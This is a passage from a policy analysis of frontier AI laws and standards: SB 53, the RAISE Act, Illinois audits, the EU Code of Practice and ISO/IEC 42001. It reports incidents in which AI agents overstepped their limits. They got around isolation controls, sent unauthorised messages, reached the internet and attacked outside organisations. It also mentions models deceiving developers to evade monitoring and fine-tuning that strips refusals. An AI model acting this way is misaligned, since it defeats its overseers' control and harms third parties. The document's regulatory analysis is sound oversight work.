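SB 53 widens the review from the model to the company, but it covers only catastrophic risk. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The hospital scheduling agent that misreads an abbreviation would not qualify even if it delayed many patients, because it does none of these things.

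The revenue threshold also creates a gap. The hypothetical laboratory that sells nothing would not owe the state a framework or summaries of internal risk, even though it uses its models only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it. Revenue is easier to verify than spending, and the threshold spares young companies, but revenue is a poor measure of the risks a developer takes in its own laboratory.

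### How a company's own promises become enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the company fails to comply, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing reports and false statements. Only large developers face these fines, so a smaller frontier developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law but face no penalty under SB 53.

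The company still mostly decides what to promise. Its framework must describe how it approaches thresholds and safeguards, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or a limit on acceptable risk. A company can also change its framework at any time, though it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, and it did not require the company to keep the pledge.

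An early dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released that same month as the company's first model to reach the "High" cyber level in its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate by itself for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model's safety report had clarified it. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy.

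The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If the case went to court, a judge would have to interpret a document that the defendant wrote. SB 53 has no rule for resolving ambiguities against the author, so a vague promise is safer for a developer than a precise one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

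The duty still has some force. An outsider can now compare a model's published safety report with the framework and report any mismatch to a prosecutor, as the Midas Project effectively did within days of the release. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company to publish a strict framework and follow a looser one, though the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

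This design follows the "trust but verify" approach in the state-commissioned *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards, and the government gets ways to check them. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. A company's framework must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to let one verify its claims.

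### Incidents, whistleblowers and the first year of the law

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury
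- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it could qualify only as deception. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived the company and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. In an executive order of 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider extending the definition to "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

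The deadline depends on when a developer "discovers" an incident. The law doesn't define "discovers", as lawyers noted in Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 19 July, which would put the deadline at 3 August. But some of its staff had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. If those had counted as an incident, a report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the break-in.

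SB 53 doesn't require a developer to notify the victims. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. A report from OpenAI about the Australian Medicare portal might have reached officials in California while Australian officials still knew nothing. The exemption protects details that could help attackers, and the law does let officials pass reports to the federal government.

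The other way the state could learn of a problem is through whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the agents' message board would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

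Carnegie discussed the law again in November 2026 in *Trust but Verify*, by 13 authors led by Scott Singer. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before the state commits to stricter rules that might not work. They think three choices will shape the law's results for years: which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. They also want the state to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

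The law's text shows why each of these is difficult. Coverage depends on definitions that only the legislature can change. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that lawmakers removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general revise the definitions. It is unclear how detailed a framework must be, because developers have to describe only how they "approach" each subject. Sorting incident reports requires staff who can tell a minor fault from an early warning, but the agency responsible mainly handles disaster response. In the law's first weeks, the agency had published contact details for reports but no official reporting system.

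When the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, he relied on older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. He also wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, neither of which SB 53 allows him to seek. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No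 court has ruled on the allegations.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill was stricter and had its own threshold, which combined 10²⁶ operations with more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that legislators replaced this threshold with California's definitions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The shared definitions avoid a result that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared, in which the same model counts as a frontier model in one state but not in another.

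New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. That power could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office may be able to clarify vague terms without waiting for the legislature. The department also supervises banks and insurers, which fits the comparison between AI developers and financial firms.

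Large developers must file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and they share the cost of running the system. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the statement covers identity, contact details and ownership. The department therefore learns early who the developer is, but the filing doesn't show whether the model is safe.

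The penalties in New York's act fell during negotiations. The original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The later text allows $1 million and $3 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The act has no whistleblower provisions.

### Annual audits in Illinois

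Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, largely follows the California and New York laws but also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

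Law firms describe the subject of the audit differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations". Skadden describes a check on whether the developer has complied with the act and on its internal controls for doing so, and Greenberg Traurig's account is similar. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether every model can help with biological weapons, and then runs those tests, a compliance auditor can report success even if the tests were too easy, whereas an auditor of risks would have to judge the tests themselves.

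Even a compliance audit would improve on California's arrangement, in which the developer supplies the main evidence that it follows its own framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an audit would have given an outsider access to the records. But audits are scheduled by calendar date, and developers release models every few months, so an auditor will often examine a release decision long after customers have the model.

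Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also says Illinois protects whistleblowers better than California does because Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. SB 53 already requires all three from large developers, so Illinois's advantage seems smaller than the firm suggests.

### Suppliers and the vetoed SB 1047

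California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, had a wider reach, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of covered models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and outside auditors would have checked developers' compliance. SB 53 dropped the audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in February 2026 that they might return.

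SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers. Cloud hosts and evaluation contractors appear only if a developer chooses to discuss them in its framework, for example when explaining how it protects unreleased weights. Giving a model to a contractor mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment under SB 53, so it requires no transparency report. In the Anthropic tests that breached three organisations, the evaluation partner would have had no duty under SB 53 to check that the machines were offline.

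A developer can impose safety terms on its suppliers by contract. This works less well with a cloud provider, which may be much larger than the developer and unwilling to accept its terms. The cloud provider is also best placed to notice a large training run that a developer has not disclosed to anyone.

### California's auditor laws and the proposals of November 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits without requiring them. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029 anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must register, and auditors may not review their own earlier work. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, in a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact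 that the developer had such an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. That gives developers some reason to pay for one. Newsom's September order brought forward the deadlines for setting up both schemes to 2027.

The experts he convened under the same order proposed much stronger rules on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards itself, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under their proposal, the state could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

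State standards would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a developer can comply by keeping modest promises. Officials would also have to decide what counts as adequate testing, which the companies disagree about, and revise that decision as models change. The proposals need legislation. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects any serious challenge to come through the courts because he thinks Congress is unlikely to override the state's rules soon.

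## The EU Code of Practice, from the model to its downstream users

The EU's AI Act sets binding safety duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet them. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer that declines to sign the code must still obey the Act if it offers models in the EU.

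### A voluntary code and a binding law

The duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or images. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that stems from the abilities of the most advanced models. Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a provider can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, according to CSIS.

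Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. An open licence can exempt a provider from some of the documentation, but not if the model poses systemic risk, as the news site Arab48 explains in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises four further duties for providers of systemic-risk models: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

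The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code turns them into procedures. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

Sources differ on how much protection signing the Code gives. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", in which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the safety chapter, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can therefore still find a signatory in breach. The practical benefits of signing are less paperwork and more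 certainty. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed in full, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

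A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties, but has to work out for itself what evidence will satisfy the AI Office. It also has more room to argue about what those duties require. For example, the Act does not require outside evaluators, so Meta, which has not signed, could claim that good internal tests are enough, whereas signatories have promised to use outside evaluators in most cases.

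### The framework and the decision to proceed

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, similar to the frameworks developers already write for themselves. The framework must describe the levels of risk the company recognises, the safeguards for each, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, the company must check whether it has followed the framework and record any lapses.

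The company must also state in its framework when it will run lighter tests during development, but the chapter does not specify the timing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests testing at each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods), and again before more teams get access or the model gets new tools.

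The company then identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four: loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also consider other possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The list still covers only harms that are specific to the most advanced models and can spread at scale, so it would leave out errors like the hospital scheduling agent's.

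The company measures each risk with state-of-the-art model evaluations and some open-ended testing. Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, using at least the skills and tools that a realistic attacker would have. The chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The company must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It can use either numbers or words such as "moderate", so two companies could comply and still produce estimates that officials cannot compare.

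Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four main risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and apply a safety margin. In METR's template, a model reaches one cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose a developer adopts that tier and its tests put a new model at six hours. If such tests have tended to underestimate this figure by a quarter, the true figure could be eight hours, and the developer should apply the safeguards for that tier.

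A signatory may proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, so the rule covers internal use as well as release. The chapter has no explicit exception for a company whose rivals have weaker protections, but Anthropic, which signed the Code in full, added an exception of this kind to its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could avoid a conflict with the Code by setting them loosely.

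### The model report

The Code's nearest equivalent to a pre-deployment review is the Safety and Security Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what could make that judgement wrong, and how it decided to proceed. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored. It must also describe how the signatory uses the model to develop or test other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months.

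The AI Office gets the report with no redactions except those that national security law requires. That exception could matter for American developers if the US government classifies part of what it learns from its own cyber tests. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The company must submit the report by the time it puts the model on the market, but it can release the model before the AI Office has approved or read the report. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version without delay. Officials may therefore receive most of the evidence three weeks after customers get the model. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

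### Outside evaluators and two exceptions

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless one of two exceptions applies. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not know of any other difference that would raise the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a developer's most capable model yet probably would not.

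The other exception applies when a company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while few organisations can do these evaluations, but it could also excuse a company that offers terms no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office should be able to spot this, because the company must justify using the exception in its model report.

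After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exception applies. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

### Security and incident reports

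The security rules require a company to state which attackers it is protecting its models against. At a minimum, these include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The minimum list does not name foreign intelligence services, but the company must add any other attackers it expects. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models, and therefore has to isolate models in sandboxes. The stated purpose of the sandboxes is to stop a model from copying out its own weights, which is narrower than stopping it from attacking other organisations, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

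A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

When a model causes serious harm, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Consequence | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
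| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company's duty to report begins when it reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm, even if it has no proof. If the Code applied to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI traced to its agents on 19 July, the first report was due by 24 July, ten days before the likely deadline under California's SB 53. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but the chapter does not require the company to tell the victims.

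### Beyond the model

The safety chapter applies to providers of models, not to providers of finished AI systems. But several provisions require a model provider to consider the systems in which its model will run. Tests must match the expected context of use, so a provider that plans to sell a coding agent should test the model with the ability to run code. The provider must also explain in its model report what it assumed about how others would build the model into their products. If the provider sells its own products that use the model, it must monitor the model inside them.

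The developer must also update the model report when the model's use or integration changes materially, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a developer tests a model mainly for answering questions, and a year later its customers are running thousands of copies as agents that can move money. The original argument for accepting the risk may no longer hold, and the developer would have to make a new one. The chapter lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, which partly answers De Mooy's objection that the US review looks at one model at a time. But a developer only has to describe the integrations it knows about.

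The Code also requires the developer to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, up to the board. It can satisfy this by appointing a senior executive who monitors the risk and has no responsibility for research or products. The developer must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which it might demonstrate by anonymously surveying staff on whether they feel able to raise concerns.

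The Code covers suppliers in less detail. Contractors who might have access to unreleased weights must pass background checks, and outside evaluators need suitable information security. It is unclear whether either rule would have made anyone check the internet connection in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

### What developers owe to the firms that build on their models

Under the Act, a provider must give documentation to firms that build its model into their products. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's standard form for this documentation. In the hospital example, the software firm that built the scheduling agent should receive a description of the model's capabilities and limits, but not the developer's full model report, which goes to the AI Office. The firm might learn from the description that the model is unreliable with unusual abbreviations, but it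 would still have to test its agent on the hospital's records. If the agent counts as a high-risk system, the firm will also have to complete a conformity assessment once the Act's postponed rules for such systems apply.

A firm that does not get the information can complain to the Commission, which set up a channel for this in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The complaint can be about any suspected breach of the provider's duties, including those on systemic risk. Small firms may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

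### When a modifier becomes a provider

A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines consider whether the modification used more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

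Four invented modifications of a systemic-risk model show how this works.

| Original training, in operations | Modification, in operations | Threshold, in operations | Presumed to be a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Unknown to the modifier | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10²⁵ | No |

In the middle two rows, the same amount of work leads to different results. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers. The rule also becomes looser as models grow. If the original model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a firm could use 3 × 10²⁵ to modify it and stay below the threshold. Yet a new model trained with a third of the operations used for that modification would already be presumed to pose systemic risk.

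According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), even a firm that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification. The rule does not apply to the original developer, whose later training always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The last row shows a case the rule misses. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model and trains it on a few thousand examples of answers to dangerous requests until it stops refusing them. This takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/33,000 of the threshold. The training may add no new knowledge, but anyone with a copy can now get help with a weapon, which the original model would have refused.

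Removing a safeguard could in principle meet the legal test for becoming a provider, because it may significantly change the model's systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission will judge significance case by case. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original computing power. A firm that removed a safeguard using less computing power than that, and read only the FAQ, would reasonably conclude that it had no duties.

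The Code requires the original developer to build safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to train them away, and to take into account how it distributes the model. This can work for a closed model, because a developer that lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers can inspect their training data and test the result. A developer that publishes the weights can only filter dangerous material out of the training data beforehand or delay publication.

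A related gap concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Maldonado points out that the smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, and argues for legal definitions based on capability instead of computing power.

Lowering the one-third threshold would not solve the problem of modifications that take little compute, because a threshold low enough to cover the last row would also cover many harmless changes, such as a retailer training a model to answer questions about returns. A rule based on a modification's effect would work better. For example, a firm could become a provider if it knowingly weakened safeguards against one of the four main risks and then distributed the result. This rule would cover a company that sells access to a modified model, but it would do little about an anonymous person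 who uploads one.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. In the first year, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers, which remain its preferred first step, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If discussions fail, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, or order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

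The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, could give the Commission's evaluators deep access. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. British and American testers, by contrast, depend on developers' consent for access.

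The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The EU does not approve models in advance, but it can block one before release if it learns of a problem in time. It may learn too late, since the full model report can arrive after the release.

Staffing may be another constraint. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

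The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

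It is not entirely clear whether these requests were legally binding. Mondaq says they were, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and dates them to 24 August. In the Act's parallel procedure for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. A company that sells products in the EU would probably answer anyway, because the next step could be a demand for access to its model.

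In October the Commission confirmed that it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

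Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to models under test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Act covers a test only if it goes wrong, which gives a developer little guidance beforehand.

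The Commission's guidelines support a broader reading. As quoted in METR's template, they define a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of its main training run and require the provider to assess risk throughout. But this duty applies only if the company is the provider of a model that the Act covers. This is easier to argue for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release before the attack on Hugging Face, than for the unreleased research model.

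The Commission may soon test its reading in formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to open them that month or in January. People familiar with the plan said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, received on 24 November. The Commission has not announced proceedings or fined either company.

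### Should model makers answer for other people's uses?

Critics object that the Code makes developers responsible for what their customers do, often out of the developers' sight. Monitoring customers' use costs money and may intrude on their privacy. Maldonado, who writes about frontier AI laws in general, argues that these laws should deal with the exceptional dangers of advanced models and leave harms that depend on how people use a system, such as discrimination and surveillance, to other laws.

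Defenders of the Code can reply that only the developer can test the model properly, because it has the training data and the version of the model without safeguards. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, that ability exists before any customer builds a product. If customers did the testing instead, each would pay for the same test with less access than the developer has, and none of them could correct the model itself.

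The reply is convincing for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where most of the danger comes from what the model can do, but weaker for manipulation. A developer can measure how persuasive a model is, but the maker of a companion app decides the model's personality, what it remembers about each user, and whether the app targets lonely people. The Code limits the developer's burden here by covering only large-scale effects and uses the developer could reasonably foresee. Developers of open-weight models have the strongest complaint, since under the Code they should plan for modifications they can neither see nor reverse.

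Developers also depend on their customers for much of the information the Code requires. A developer that has signed the Code must update its model report when the model's use changes materially, but its customers have not signed and have no duty under it to report such changes. Unless the developer hosts the model and can monitor its use, it will have to write that duty into its contracts.

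## Certification standards for organisations and for products

A company that wants assurances from a supplier or customer can negotiate each one in a contract or ask for a certificate, which is an outside body's statement that something meets a published standard. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* defines assurance broadly enough to cover a system, a process, a document, a product or a whole organisation. A buyer therefore has to check what the auditor examined, because a certificate for a company's procedures can look much like one for its chatbot.

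### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all list certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard that sets requirements for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard. BSI (2025), the British national standards body, expects interest from retailers, hospitals and carmakers, among others.

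ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit both carmakers and frontier developers, so it can't set a virology test score above which a model needs stronger safeguards. It requires each organisation to assess its own risks and choose controls to match. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

The audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. The auditor first spends a day or two reviewing policies and documents to see whether the organisation is ready, then one to three weeks interviewing staff and watching how the processes work. The Cloud Security Alliance explains elsewhere that the usual starting point is the Statement of Applicability, in which the organisation gives its reasons for including or excluding each control listed in the standard.

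Suppose a developer's procedure requires two managers to read and sign the safety report before each release. The auditor can pick five recent releases, ask for the signatures and interview the managers. A missing signature would count against the developer. The auditor mostly doesn't assess whether the managers were right to sign, and doesn't have to test the model.

Certificates also last longer than models. A Google certificate for ISO 9001, a different management standard, runs from June 2024 to June 2027 (EY CertifyPoint, *Certificate*, 2025), with smaller surveillance audits in between. ISO/IEC 42001 audits follow the same general rules, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in three years.

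Audits of procedures are still worthwhile because they can find management failures, such as OpenAI's failure to pass on warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

The result of a certification audit depends on the auditor's skill. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a companion standard that sets competence and impartiality rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. When it came out, a BSI director warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*. BSI sells audits and would benefit if buyers avoided its cheaper competitors, but without such a standard, buyers have few ways to tell whether an auditor is careful.

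### The company chooses what the certificate covers

Before the audit, the organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers. Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, writes that its clients generally choose their customer-facing systems, since it is usually customers who ask for a certificate. Clients can choose a broader scope and may also be able to choose a very narrow one. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's concept of an organisation as flexible in its answer to whether a company can certify a single department.

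According to the short version of the scope in OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, the company's AI management system covers "consumer and business AI products and models", in its role as both a producer and a provider of AI. This is broader than the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate for information security, which, according to the same page, covers only the services supporting the OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu.

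The wording is ambiguous about research models. If "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, the scope may leave out a model that OpenAI never intends to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The scope includes that model if the phrase describes only the products. A customer would need the certificate itself, and probably the Statement of Applicability, to know which reading is correct. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a chart of which audits cover which products, does not help because it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

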